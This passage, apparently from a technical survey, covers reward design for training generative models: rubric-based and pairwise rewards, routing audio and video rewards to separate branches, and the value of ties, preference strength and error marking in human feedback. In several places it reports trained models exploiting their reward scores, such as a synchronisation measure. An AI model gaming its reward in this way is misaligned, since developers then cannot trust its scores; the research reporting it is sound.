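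Even though the coverage reward checked every criterion separately, the judge almost never preferred answers from the model trained with it to the original model's. Adding two general criteria barely helped, because they were only two more items in a long sum.

A single holistic preference did almost as well as FORK. On HealthBench, an outside test of medical conversations, the holistic reward won 71.6% of comparisons and FORK won 74.1%, and with a different judge prompt the holistic reward was slightly ahead. The holistic reward had an advantage because it trained the policy to beat the original model's answer, which is also what the test measured. FORK's clearer benefit was that its answers covered more of the rubric's criteria. The amount of exploitation also depended on the subject. On science questions, judges preferred the answers from the coverage reward 38.6% of the time and those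 from FORK 61.5% of the time.

### Separating the criteria from the curriculum and the comparisons

Motwani and colleagues tried to prevent exploitation by changing the target during training. Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, starts with one criterion for short stories and adds another every 100 steps until it has all 13. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of stories in a group of $G$ on each active criterion, and a story's reward is its weighted win rate:

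$$R_i = \sum_{m} w_m \,\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} y^{(m)}_{ij}$$

Here $y^{(m)}_{ij}$ is 1 if story $i$ beats story $j$ on criterion $m$ and 0 otherwise. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so when all 13 are active, each earlier criterion gets about 4%. Win rates put every criterion on the same scale but discard the size of each win.

The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained models on one criterion at a time, performance on that criterion kept improving but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. With enough training, a model can exploit a separate score just as easily as a combined one.

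In a blind test, three professional annotators judged 500 pairs each and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. In the main competing method, a judge read all the criteria in a fixed rubric and gave each story one absolute score. On FictionBench, which uses an AI judge, the fixed-rubric method's win rate over the original model levelled off at 55% to 65%, while the new method's reached about 75% by training step 1,300. The human annotators did not compare the two methods.

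The new method differs from the rival in several ways. Motwani and colleagues tested versions with either the curriculum or pairwise scoring, but not both.

| Test | Fixed rubric, absolute scores | Fixed rubric, pairwise | Curriculum, absolute scores | Curriculum, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FictionBench win rate | 57.5% | 69.6% | 55.7% | 73.9% |
| Creative Writing V3 win rate | 61.1% | 68.2% | 61.4% | 69.3% |
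| Creative Writing V3 Elo | 1210 | 1195 | 1357 | 1577 |
| LechMazur writing score | 80.3 | 82.0 | 79.6 | 80.9 |
| HealthBench improvement | 8.3% | – | 13.4% | 14.6% |

Pairwise scoring explains most of the gain in creative writing when measured by win rate, and the curriculum adds little. However, the curriculum adds a lot to the Elo rating on one of the same tests, while pairwise scoring alone adds nothing. FictionBench uses only 40 pairs of stories per evaluation, so chance could easily produce the four-point difference between the two pairwise versions. Changing the order of the criteria had a larger effect, moving the result from 73.9% to 81.0%.

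On medical questions, the curriculum was clearly more important. Motwani and colleagues suggest that comparing answers helps less here because a judge can give consistent absolute scores for criteria such as "lists all side effects". It is harder to score whether a story has a clear plot without another story to compare it with.

None of these versions isolates the effect of splitting the rubric, since only one of them combines pairwise scoring with a fixed set of criteria. The criterion dilution theorem predicts that separate verdicts carry much more information about each criterion. Testing this directly would require two pairwise judges with all 13 criteria active from the start, one giving a single verdict on each pair of stories and the other giving 13, one for each criterion.

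## Outputs that join text, images and sound

Most of the qualities in the last section belong to one component, such as the sharpness of a picture or the factual accuracy of a text. When an output joins several media, other qualities exist only in the combination, such as whether a speaker's lips match the words or whether a caption fits its picture. These qualities make both judging and training harder, because a fault in the combination may not come from any single component.

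### Why scores for each component are not enough

Suppose a model can explain either a single canal lock or a staircase of several locks, and can draw either. Both texts are accurate and both pictures are realistic, so each text and each picture gets 4 out of 5. A judge who sees the complete answer takes off 3 points if the picture shows a different kind of lock from the one the text explains.

| Text | Picture | Sum of component scores | Judge's score |
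|---|---|---|---|
| Single lock | Single lock | 8 | 8 |
| Single lock | Staircase | 8 | 5 |
| Staircase | Single lock | 8 | 5 |
| Staircase | Staircase | 8 | 8 |

More accurate component scores could not solve this. The first two answers have the same text, so ranking the first above the second requires a higher score for the single-lock picture. Ranking the fourth above the third requires a higher score for the staircase picture. A picture scorer without access to the text cannot meet both requirements. This holds for any method of combining the scores in which a higher picture score never lowers the total.

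Checking each component against the prompt helps only when the prompt is specific enough. If the user asks about a staircase of locks, a scorer can separately reject text about a single lock and a picture of one. But "How does a canal lock work?" allows either a single lock or a staircase, so the text and the picture can each fit the prompt without matching each other. Similarly, a user may ask for a video of a slamming gate without specifying exactly when it slams, so the picture and the sound can both follow the prompt and still be half a second apart.

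Text and pictures also need to complement each other, not just agree. In *A High Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) score illustrated answers on image-text synergy, a measure that rewards this and penalises text that merely describes the picture. They fine-tuned four models on up to 200,000 illustrated answers. One of the models, BAGEL, improved from 2.87 to 4.02 on synergy but only from 4.23 to 4.25 on image quality. The scores came from an AI evaluator, but they suggest that pictures can become much more useful beside a text even when their own quality hardly changes.

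### What annotators record about mixed outputs

In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,459 preference annotations for conversations that mix text and pictures. AI agents played both the user and the assistant, starting from 15,604 questions and using tools to generate, edit or find images. Some of the questions came from Align-Anything-200K, an earlier data set from several of the same researchers. The project behind that data set uses written feedback to train models across many media.

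Thirty full-time annotators judged each turn of a conversation on whether the text and images matched, how good the images looked, whether the turn fitted the context, and how good the text was. They then judged the whole conversation on five more qualities, including how helpful it was, whether its style was consistent and whether it covered the crucial steps. They gave scores, compared alternatives and wrote critiques.

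Ratings of image-text consistency and visual quality had a correlation of up to 0.81. Chen and colleagues suggest that people need to see each medium clearly before they can judge whether the two fit together. A halo effect could produce the same pattern, if an attractive picture also seems to match its text better. Whatever the cause, separating the weights of two dimensions with this correlation would take about three times as many labels as if they were unrelated.

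Feng and colleagues asked experts only for scores. Their data set, InterSyn, contains about 1.8 million illustrated answers that AI models wrote and refined. To train SynJudge, the evaluator that measured synergy, ten experts scored 48,000 responses on text completeness, image completeness, image quality and synergy. Several experts scored each response and discussed any differences until they agreed on one score. Discussion may have made the scores more accurate, but the final scores don't show where the experts disagreed. Because the experts did not choose between whole answers, their scores also cannot show how the four qualities combine into a preference.

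Huang and colleagues showed annotators two video clips with sound and asked them to choose the better one and tick the dimensions that supported their choice. Most pairs came from the same generator with different random seeds, so the clips were of similar quality. The ticks record why the annotator preferred the winner, but not what was better about the loser. If an annotator chooses a clip for its sound, the data do not show whether the other clip had the better picture.

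| Data set | Human judgements | What people recorded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterMT | 32,459 annotations | Scores and comparisons on nine dimensions, with critiques | People and AI judges: about 60% on single turns, lower on whole conversations |
| SynJudge's training and validation data | 48,000 responses | Scores on four dimensions | Experts discussed differences until they agreed |
| VAPref-10K (used for VA-Judger) | About 10,300 pairs | Overall choice and the dimensions that supported it | People and Gemini 3.1 Pro: 80% on easy pairs, 60% on hard ones |

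A 60% agreement rate between people and an AI judge is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree. Gemini would be almost as reliable as another person if two annotators agreed on only 65% of the hard video pairs, but much less reliable if they agreed on 90%.

On InterMT's benchmark, the best correlation between an AI model's scores and people's was 0.36 for image-text consistency and 0.13 for visual quality, so the combination was not especially hard for AI judges to assess. The same models did little better than chance at comparing pairs, with average accuracies of 50% to 55%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

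### Predicting the overall choice from separate scores

Huang and colleagues tested whether automatic scores for separate qualities could predict which clip people preferred. Their benchmark has 400 easy pairs, 250 hard pairs from a familiar generator and 500 pairs from commercial generators whose clips were not in VA-Judger's training data.

| Predictor | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | New generators | All pairs |
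|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 62.3% | 53.2% | 48.4% | 54.3% |
| Audio quality | 58.5% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 50.4% |
| Synchronisation | 61.5% | 46.8% | 48.2% | 52.5% |
| Seven automatic scores, standardised and averaged | 67.0% | 58.0% | 52.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni, the AI model behind VA-Judger, before training | 63.3% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| VA-Judger | 76.3% | 66.0% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

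The averaged scores included measures of how well sound and picture fit together, such as synchronisation and similarity, but they still did little better than guessing on clips from new generators. VA-Judger, which takes the prompt and both complete clips as input, did about ten points better overall.

This fits the researchers' view that people do not judge video with sound by adding up separate qualities, but there are two simpler explanations. The average weighted all seven scores equally, and a regression on human choices might have found better weights. The automatic scores could also be poor measures of what people see and hear. Researchers could test their view more directly by having people judge each component and the fit between components separately, then checking how well a weighted sum of those judgements predicts the overall choice.

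One automatic score, CLAP, did much better than the average on the new generators. CLAP measures how well the sound matches the prompt, and it agreed with people on 66.2% of those pairs, slightly more than VA-Judger. It was the best of about thirty measures and did hardly better than chance on the other two sets, so some of that result may be luck. The result could also mean that commercial generators now make such good pictures that whether the right sound is present matters more.

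VA-Judger was trained on the annotators' reasons as well as their choices. In the final training stage, half of the reward depended on choosing the same clip as the annotator. The other half was the share of the dimensions ticked by the annotator as reasons on which VA-Judger scored the annotator's chosen clip higher. If the annotator ticked audio quality and consistency, and VA-Judger chose the same clip but scored it higher only on audio quality, the reward was 0.75. The benchmark compares the fully trained model with the untrained one, so it does not separate the effect of training on reasons from the effect of training on choices.

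### Sending each reward to the branch it concerns

A developer who has separate scores must still apply each one to the right part of the generator. LTX-2, a model with 19 billion parameters, has a video branch and an audio branch that exchange information as they generate a clip. Ordinary GRPO gives both branches the same advantage, even though the video and audio advantages conflicted in nearly half of the clips Zhang and colleagues examined.

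Their method, OmniNFT, calculates three advantages for each clip: one for video ($A_v$), one for audio ($A_a$) and one for synchronisation ($A_{av}$). Each branch receives its own advantage plus the shared one:

$$\tilde A_v = A_v + A_{av}, \qquad \tilde A_a = A_a + A_{av}$$

Suppose a clip has a video advantage of −0.4, an audio advantage of +0.3 and a synchronisation advantage of +0.2. Adding the synchronisation advantage to each of the other two gives the video branch −0.2 and the audio branch +0.5. Summing all three would give both branches +0.1, which would reinforce the poor video.

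OmniNFT then turns each branch's advantage into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}(\tilde A, -1, 1)$$

The clip function limits the advantage to between −1 and 1. Training pulls the branch towards its part of the audio-video clip with weight $w$ and pushes it away with weight $1-w$. In the example, $w$ is 0.4 for the video branch, so the push is stronger, and 0.75 for the audio branch, so the pull is stronger. The single sum would give both branches a $w$ of 0.55.

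Routing does not separate the branches completely, because the video branch takes the audio branch's internal states as input, and the video training signal flows back through that connection. Zhang and colleagues therefore reduced this flow by a tenth in the first ten layers, which mostly handle sound alone. They also weighted the parts of the picture most closely connected with the sound, such as a speaker's mouth, up to 2.5 times as heavily. The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time.

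| Training | Video quality | Audio quality | Desynchronisation (lower is better) | Audio-video similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LTX-2) | 2.038 | 5.197 | 0.569 | 0.232 |
| One shared advantage | 3.209 | 5.523 | 0.412 | 0.233 |
| Separate advantages for each branch | 3.264 | 5.399 | 0.322 | 0.248 |
| Plus weaker flow from video to audio | 3.246 | 5.917 | 0.334 | 0.252 |
| Plus extra weight on sounding regions | 3.326 | 5.715 | 0.269 | 0.262 |

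Routing alone cut desynchronisation by 22%, from 0.412 to 0.322, possibly because it removes an irrelevant reward from each branch. If the three advantages were unrelated and varied equally, synchronisation would account for a third of the variation in the shared sum but half in each branch's own sum.

By the same reasoning, audio quality should also have improved, but routing lowered it from 5.523 to 5.399. It recovered only when the researchers weakened the flow from video to audio by 10% in the first ten layers. That is a large effect for such a small change, and the table has no margins of error, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

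The shared-advantage version has the same scores as the system labelled GDPO elsewhere. If they are the same system, the shared-advantage version already normalised each reward separately, so the improvement in synchronisation came from where the rewards were applied, not from putting them on a common scale.

All the rewards were automatic scores, not human labels, and they included the table's measures of video quality, audio quality and desynchronisation. Routing also raised audio-video similarity, which was not a reward, from 0.233 to 0.248, so the benefit was not limited to the rewarded scores. Neither form of training improved the match between the video and the prompt.

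*DreamX-Creator 1.0* applies the same routing rule to an open model with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning lowered desynchronisation from 0.190 to 0.135 but barely changed video quality. The error rate for spoken words rose from 11.1% to 12.3%. These figures cover the whole training stage, so they do not isolate the effect of routing.

### When viewers disagree with the automatic scores

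Huang and colleagues kept OmniNFT's training method and routing but replaced its automatic rewards with VA-Judger. For each prompt, the policy generated eight clips, and VA-Judger compared all 28 pairs. VA-Judger's audio score went to the audio branch and its video score to the video branch. Both branches also received the average of its scores for prompt match, audio-visual consistency and coherence.

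Twenty adults then compared clips from three models for 200 prompts, making 4,000 choices in all.

| Source of rewards | Desynchronisation (lower is better) | Audio-video similarity | Share of viewers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LTX-2) | 0.430 | 0.091 | 10.1% |
| OmniNFT's automatic scores | 0.226 | 0.154 | 27.6% |
| VA-Judger | 0.592 | 0.265 | 62.3% |

Viewers strongly preferred the model with the worst synchronisation score. Huang and colleagues suggest that OmniNFT had learned to exploit this score, which was one of its rewards. That would explain why viewers did not prefer OmniNFT despite its low desynchronisation, but not why training with VA-Judger raised desynchronisation above the original model's level. VA-Judger's shared reward averaged consistency with two other qualities, so it may have given timing too little weight. Viewers may also not mind a small delay if the sound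 suits the scene.

The desynchronisation score is also a doubtful measure, because people chose the clip with the lower score only 56% of the time in the benchmark of human choices. A reward for the combination is necessary, but it can still be wrong even when it goes to the correct branches.

### Keeping only the pairs that agree

Another way to handle conflicts is to remove them from the training data, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did in *JavisDiT++* when they used DPO to train a model that generates video with sound. If a clip were preferred for its picture despite having worse sound, training on that pair would also push the model towards the worse sound.

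For each of 30,000 prompts, the researchers took three generated clips and one real recording. They scored the audio, the video and the combination separately, and kept a pair only if the winner led on all three scores. This left about 25,000 pairs. This is the same rule as the filter for dominant outputs in the last section, but with one score for each of the two components and one for their relation. The table compares this rule with choosing winners by the average of all the scores.

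| Selection of pairs | Video distance from real clips | Audio distance from real clips | Desynchronisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 221.3 | 5.51 | 0.807 |
| Average of all scores | 199.7 | 5.28 | 0.810 |
| Winner leads on audio, video and combination | 198.5 | 5.32 | 0.776 |
| The same, without real recordings | 234.7 | 5.43 | 0.833 |

Lower scores are better on every measure. The averaging rule improved the picture and sound but not their timing, whereas the stricter rule improved all three. Picture and sound quality were almost the same under both rules, so the stricter rule's advantage was mainly in how well the two fit together.

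Real recordings supplied about 70% of the winners, and without them the model did worse than before on video and timing. Liu and colleagues explain that the generated clips were often too similar to teach the model much. Much of the training may therefore have taught it to imitate real clips rather than choose between its own. The scores were again computed automatically. In a test with 100 prompts, volunteers preferred the model with preference training to the one without it, but they did not compare the two selection rules.

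Filtering needs no changes to the generator, since the label on each remaining pair applies to both sound and picture. But it discards clips with good sound and a poor picture, which OmniNFT can still use to train the audio branch.

### Varying one medium at a time

OmniNFT sends the synchronisation advantage to both branches because it cannot separate their contributions. Comparing clips may also be unfair. A steady hum over still water is easy to synchronise, while footsteps and a slamming gate give the model many chances to mistime a sound. The quiet clip may therefore score higher even if the generator timed the busy clip more skilfully.

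*AV-GRPO* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by holding one medium fixed. The generator first makes a complete clip. It then keeps the audio, for example, and generates a group of new videos to go with it. All the videos have to synchronise with the same audio, so any difference in reward must come from the videos.

The arithmetic is simple. With fixed audio, the total reward of video $i$ is

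$$R_i = R_{\text{audio}} + R_{\text{video},i} + R_{\text{sync},i}$$

The audio reward is the same for the whole group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Only the video branch learns from the result. After four training steps, the roles switch and the generator makes several soundtracks for one fixed video.

The generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Because the audio and video branches influence each other at every step, reusing only the finished soundtrack would not be enough. Xu and colleagues therefore save the audio's state at each step and feed the same sequence to the video branch every time. Each video can then adapt to the sound as it forms, unlike a finished video to which an editor adds a soundtrack.

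They trained LTX-2.3, a newer model with 22 billion parameters, and tested it on the same benchmark as OmniNFT. The LoRA version trains a small set of added weights, and the full version trains all the weights of the active branch.

| Training | Video quality | Audio quality | Audio-video similarity | Desynchronisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LTX-2.3) | 5.855 | 5.097 | 0.212 | 0.757 |
| GDPO, both media vary | 5.870 | 5.406 | 0.224 | 0.708 |
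| AV-GRPO, LoRA | 5.816 | 5.633 | 0.236 | 0.554 |
| AV-GRPO, full | 5.902 | 5.798 | 0.247 | 0.607 |

Audio and synchronisation improved much more than with GDPO, while video quality hardly changed. The researchers again used desynchronisation both as a training reward and as a test measure. Training one branch at a time also let them use a noise setting 40 times as high for audio as for video, and they wrote 5,760 new prompts. The comparison with GDPO therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from holding one medium fixed.

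Each group needs an extra clip to supply the fixed medium, but training only one branch saves memory. Xu and colleagues trained the full model on eight GPUs.

Changing one medium at a time could also miss improvements that require both to change. Suppose a staircase text with a staircase picture scores 9, a single-lock text with a single-lock picture scores 8, and mismatched pairs score 5. Changing only the text or only the picture of the single-lock pair lowers the score to 5, so a search that starts there and accepts only improvements would never reach the staircase pair. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method reaches the joint optimum, but the proof assumes that neither medium constrains the other too tightly.

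### The same idea for human comparisons

AV-GRPO uses automatic rewards, but its principle also applies to human labels. If two outputs differ in only one component, a binary label shows which version of that component the judge preferred, without anyone having to mark a passage or fill in a rubric.

In the original pair of canal answers, A had the better text and narration and B had the better picture. Suppose the annotator instead compares A with a copy of A that contains B's picture. The text and narration cancel out, so the weighted gap is −0.5, a third of the picture gap of −1.5, and the annotator prefers A's own picture 38% of the time. If A loses most of these comparisons, a developer knows that the picture is responsible.

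Each label is still weak evidence about the size of the picture gap. It carries 0.026 units of Fisher information, about as much as an ordinary holistic label under the dilution theorem. But here the gaps on text and audio really are known, because both are zero.

Asking directly about realism would take fewer comparisons. The developer would need about 12 for the estimated picture gap to be twice its standard error, but about 70 if annotators compared whole answers with one picture swapped. The difference might be smaller in practice, because annotators may concentrate on the picture when nothing else has changed.

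Swapping one component does not show which quality decided the preference, though. B's picture might have won because it was more realistic or because it was more relevant. Developers who need to know both the component and the quality can swap one component and ask about one named quality.

### Separating a good picture from a good fit

The result can also depend on the components that stay fixed. Suppose annotators prefer the single-lock picture 80% of the time with the single-lock text, but only 20% with the staircase text. A developer who tested the pictures only with the single-lock text would conclude that the single-lock picture is better.

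Testing the pictures with both texts separates a picture's own quality from its fit with the text. The log odds for the single-lock picture are +1.39 with one text and −1.39 with the other. Their average is zero, so neither picture is better in general. Half the difference between them, 1.39, measures the effect of matching the text. Two sets of binary labels can therefore measure an effect that a score for the picture alone could not represent.

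Testing each component separately takes more outputs and more labels. With two versions each of the text, picture and narration, there are eight possible outputs and 12 pairs that differ in one component. With two versions each of five components, there are 32 outputs and 80 such pairs. Developers can instead test a balanced selection, as conjoint analysis does, but they need to include enough combinations to detect how the components interact.

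Small changes can also produce pairs that are too similar to be useful. DPO, for example, sometimes collapsed on pairs of texts that differed by a single edit. A model learns more from swapping a component when the two versions are clearly different.

### When a component cannot change alone

Some swaps damage the output because the new part doesn't match the rest. If a developer replaces a speaker's voice in a video with another recording of the same words, the lips no longer match the sound. Annotators may then reject the new version because of the mismatch, even if the voice is clearer. Similarly, an explanation that mentions "the red gate on the left" no longer fits if the new picture has a green gate on the right.

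Generating the new component to fit the fixed ones avoids some of this damage. Drawing several pictures for one text is fairly easy because image generators already work from text. Writing several texts for one picture requires a model that takes images as input, and making new lip movements for a fixed voice requires a generator that can match them to the sound. The new component may still differ in several ways at once. For example, a narration made to fit a faster video may have to be shorter as well as better timed.

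For some faults, there is no fact about which component is wrong. If the sound of footsteps is half a second late, the generator could move the sound earlier or the steps in the video later. Comparisons that change only the sound would show that people prefer it earlier, and comparisons that change only the video could show that they prefer the steps later. The developer still has to choose whether to train the audio or the video branch.

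## When richer feedback is worth its cost

Annotators can give much more than a choice between A and B, but every extra question takes time they could spend on more comparisons. The table lists six things a developer can ask for, starting with the smallest addition to a plain choice.

| Addition | What it reveals | How training can use it | Cost and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie option | The outputs are close, or the judge is torn | A target halfway between "A" and "B" | Almost no time, but annotators differ on how close counts as a tie |
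| Strength of preference | How much better the winner is | A larger or smaller target gap | A few seconds, but annotators use scales differently |
| A label per dimension | Which qualities favour each output | A separate reward for each quality | One more question per quality, and halo effects |
| Marked passages | Where the faults are | A reward for each passage | Careful checking, and annotators rarely mark the same words |
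| A correction | What a better output looks like | A new pair, or an example to imitate | Skill and writing time, and several corrections may be right |
| A written critique | Why an output is better and what to change | A language model has to interpret the text | Writing time, and comments cover different points |

Annotators spend much of their time reading, so annotation time does not rise steadily down the table. Highlighting passages and ticking reasons added only 36 seconds to CH-Wang and colleagues' seven-minute comparisons. But in Fine-Grained RLHF, marking every error and writing a correction took as long as comparing six pairs of answers.

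*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback formats, analyses how much information strength scores and written comments add to a pairwise choice. It uses HelpSteer3, a data set in which several annotators gave all three for each pair of responses. One annotator's choice supplied most of the available information about which response the majority preferred, and the score and comments added little. This test favours binary labels, because the majority preference is itself a binary label. The comments also carried about 0.9 bits of information about how strongly the annotator preferred the winner, though some of that may be trivial, since an annotator can simply write "much better".

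### Does it help to ask how much better?

The usual reward model loss needs only a small change to accept graded labels. Let $d$ be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. Let $z$ be 1 if the annotator prefers A, 0 if the annotator prefers B, 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 if A is slightly better. The loss is then

$$L = -z\log\sigma(d) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-d)$$

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the labels for a pair of outputs, A and B, average to the share of people who prefer A. If 80% of annotators prefer A, binary labels are 1 for those annotators and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.16. With a tie option scored as 0.5, 60% could answer "A" and 40% "tie". The average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that under this assumption, finer labels never increase, and can reduce, a standard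 measure of how easily a model fits noise.

They tested this by training small reward models on labels of different precision. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, whose examples differ from the training data.

| Training labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

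The tie option provided most of the gain. On examples like the training data, all four kinds of label gave almost the same accuracy.

Too many ties can lower accuracy. In another test with a fixed number of labels, making a quarter of them ties raised Gemma's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% and barely changed Llama's. When half were ties, both models did slightly worse than with none. Training only on ties failed completely, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

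In these experiments, a larger reward model graded the pairs instead of people, and the researchers sampled the grades so that they met the assumption exactly. The results therefore show that grades help if they meet that assumption. To bring human grades closer to it, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response.

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, reach the opposite conclusion from a different assumption. In their model, an annotator reports a level $k$, which is positive if A is better and negative if B is better, with no ties. The probability of each level is

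$$P(k) \propto \exp\big(\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\gamma) + \psi(k)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the true gap, $\phi$ determines how the gap affects the choice of winner, and $\psi$ determines how often annotators use each level of strength. The gap affects only the sign of $k$, so an annotator who prefers A is just as likely to call it "much better" when the gap is small as when it is large. The reported strength therefore adds no information about the size of the gap.

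Xu and colleagues rank outputs by adding up the reported levels. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, and they use strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often whichever output they prefer. If levels are positive for A and negative for B, their average is 0.5 and their variance is 7.25. If we record only +1 or −1, the average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.96. The graded labels therefore need about 21% more annotators to identify A as the winner equally reliably. Xu and colleagues prove that under these conditions, binary labels always give a lower chance of ranking errors when there are enough comparisons. Graded labels do worse because the sum includes strengths that carry no information about which output is better. Fitting the correct statistical model would give those strengths no weight, so the result would be no worse than with binary labels.

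The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether reported strength follows the true gap. If it does, the benefit of asking for strength depends on the size of that gap. Suppose an annotator perceives the true gap plus random error, distributed so that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and uses a four-level scale on which one output is "much better" whenever the perceived gap exceeds 1.1. For two equally good outputs, this scale gives 25% more Fisher information about the gap than a binary choice, and even an infinitely fine scale would give only a third more than a binary choice. For a true gap of 4, the four levels give 2.8 times as much information as a binary choice, because nearly everyone picks the same winner and the choice alone gives little information about the size of the gap.

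### Goals that depend on magnitude

Measuring the strength of preferences makes estimating scores more efficient, and for some goals it is essential. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two models that differ on three prompts. One fixes a dangerous medical error, and the other improves the style of two harmless answers. The second model wins two of the three binary comparisons, although most developers would want the first.

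Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always choose the developer's preferred model from labels that record only which response is better on each prompt. In their proof, two developers agree about the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their labels are identical, so an algorithm gives both the same model, even though they want different ones.

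The theorem matters only if training has to make trade-offs between prompts. If one model could be best on every prompt, binary labels would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum found that, in practice, ordinary DPO lowered the overall loss but raised the loss on 27% of the validation prompts they tracked.

The theorem also assumes that the labels contain no informative randomness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates do provide information, but they may not match how much a difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers one without dangerous medical advice, so the win rates are about equal even though the medical advice matters more. Most data sets also have only one label per pair, so they don't contain win rates for individual pairs.

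Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such amounts and divided each annotator's answers by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. Annotators estimated that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. For responses $y$ and $y'$ and a stated amount $w$, training minimises

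$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

In 401 trials, annotators judged three pairs of responses and then chose which they preferred of two models that differed only on those three prompts. The payment method gave more weight to the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full data. The payment method and DPO favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When they weighted each pair by the stated amount, the payment method led 56.7% to 52.8%, but it trailed 55.6% to 66.7% on differences of style. Using the amounts seems to have shifted the model's accuracy towards the important pairs without increasing the number it got right.

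The comparison changes the loss function as well as the labels, so some of the difference may come from the loss. Also, nobody paid, and people may state amounts they would not spend.

### How much a model can lose without magnitudes

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) calculate how bad the result can be. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of $m$ strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step. Further training determines which strategy the model uses for which prompts, but the model can't recognise every kind of prompt, so it must use the same strategy for many of them.

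Suppose a model can't tell easy questions from hard ones. On 90% of questions, a direct answer is better by 1 point because it is shorter. On the other 10%, checking each step avoids an error worth 20 points. The direct answer wins 90% of comparisons, but checking is better by an average of 1.1 points.

Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some goal for which the best achievable model is better than the one the algorithm produces by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The result assumes that there are far more possible prompts than either strategies or distinctions the model can make. It is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the gap is this large for typical goals.

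Whether random variation in people's choices helps depends on how the odds of a choice relate to the outputs' values. If the odds depend on the difference in value, as in the usual Bradley–Terry formula, earlier work shows that enough labels can identify the best model. If they depend on the ratio, Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss can grow in proportion to $m$. In that case, values of 20 and 10 produce the same odds as 2 and 1, so the labels don't show which prompts have more at stake. Developers usually can't check which formula real annotators follow.

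A small number of magnitude judgements removes most of the problem. An earlier result from voting theory, which Zhao and colleagues apply to training, shows that the loss stays within a constant factor if the number of these judgements grows with the square of $\log m$. A developer therefore doesn't need to ask for a magnitude on every pair. Annotators could flag especially bad responses, or rate the strength of only some preferences.

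In a small experiment, Zhao and colleagues selected 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, one of which included backtracking. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, usually preferred the answer without it. That preference is reasonable when both answers are right, but training on such labels would discourage backtracking, which prevents errors on harder questions.

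### Machine translation

Machine translation researchers have measured the costs of different feedback formats especially carefully. Their most detailed common format is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained experts mark each error and record its category and severity. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cheaper format (ESA), in which annotators mark errors as major or minor, without categories, and then score the segment from 0 to 100.

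The researchers compared the two formats on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human. They checked each format's ranking of the systems against an earlier, very thorough MQM study.

| Measure | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 49 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Hourly pay | Double | Standard |
| Pairs of systems ranked as in the earlier study | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Correlation between two groups of annotators | 0.28 | 0.48 |
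| Lower score for a segment with a planted error | 78% | 86% |
| Planted error marked | 76% | 56% |

An MQM annotation cost about 2.9 times as much as an ESA annotation, counting both time and pay, and the two methods ranked systems equally well. The correlations are less comparable, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order.

The last two rows matter for training. ESA annotators often lowered a segment's score without marking the planted error. The score is enough to rank systems, but a reward model that treats unmarked text as correct would learn to treat these errors as correct. A second ESA annotator might be the cheapest remedy. If two annotators missed errors independently, together they would mark 81% of the planted errors and cost about 30% less than one MQM expert. Real annotators probably miss some of the same errors, so the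 gain would be smaller.

The number of errors marked also varied between groups. Annotators in the earlier MQM study marked 3.4 errors per segment, while Kocmi and colleagues' MQM experts marked 0.5 on the same translations. When those experts repeated the task two months later, their marks overlapped with their earlier ones only 29% of the time.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether comparison and error marking work better together. Professional translators marked errors with MQM in one translation at a time, marked errors with MQM in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two translations on a five-point scale. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats. The researchers picked ten pairs of systems with similar quality, five for each of two languages. The last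 row counts the pairs whose difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
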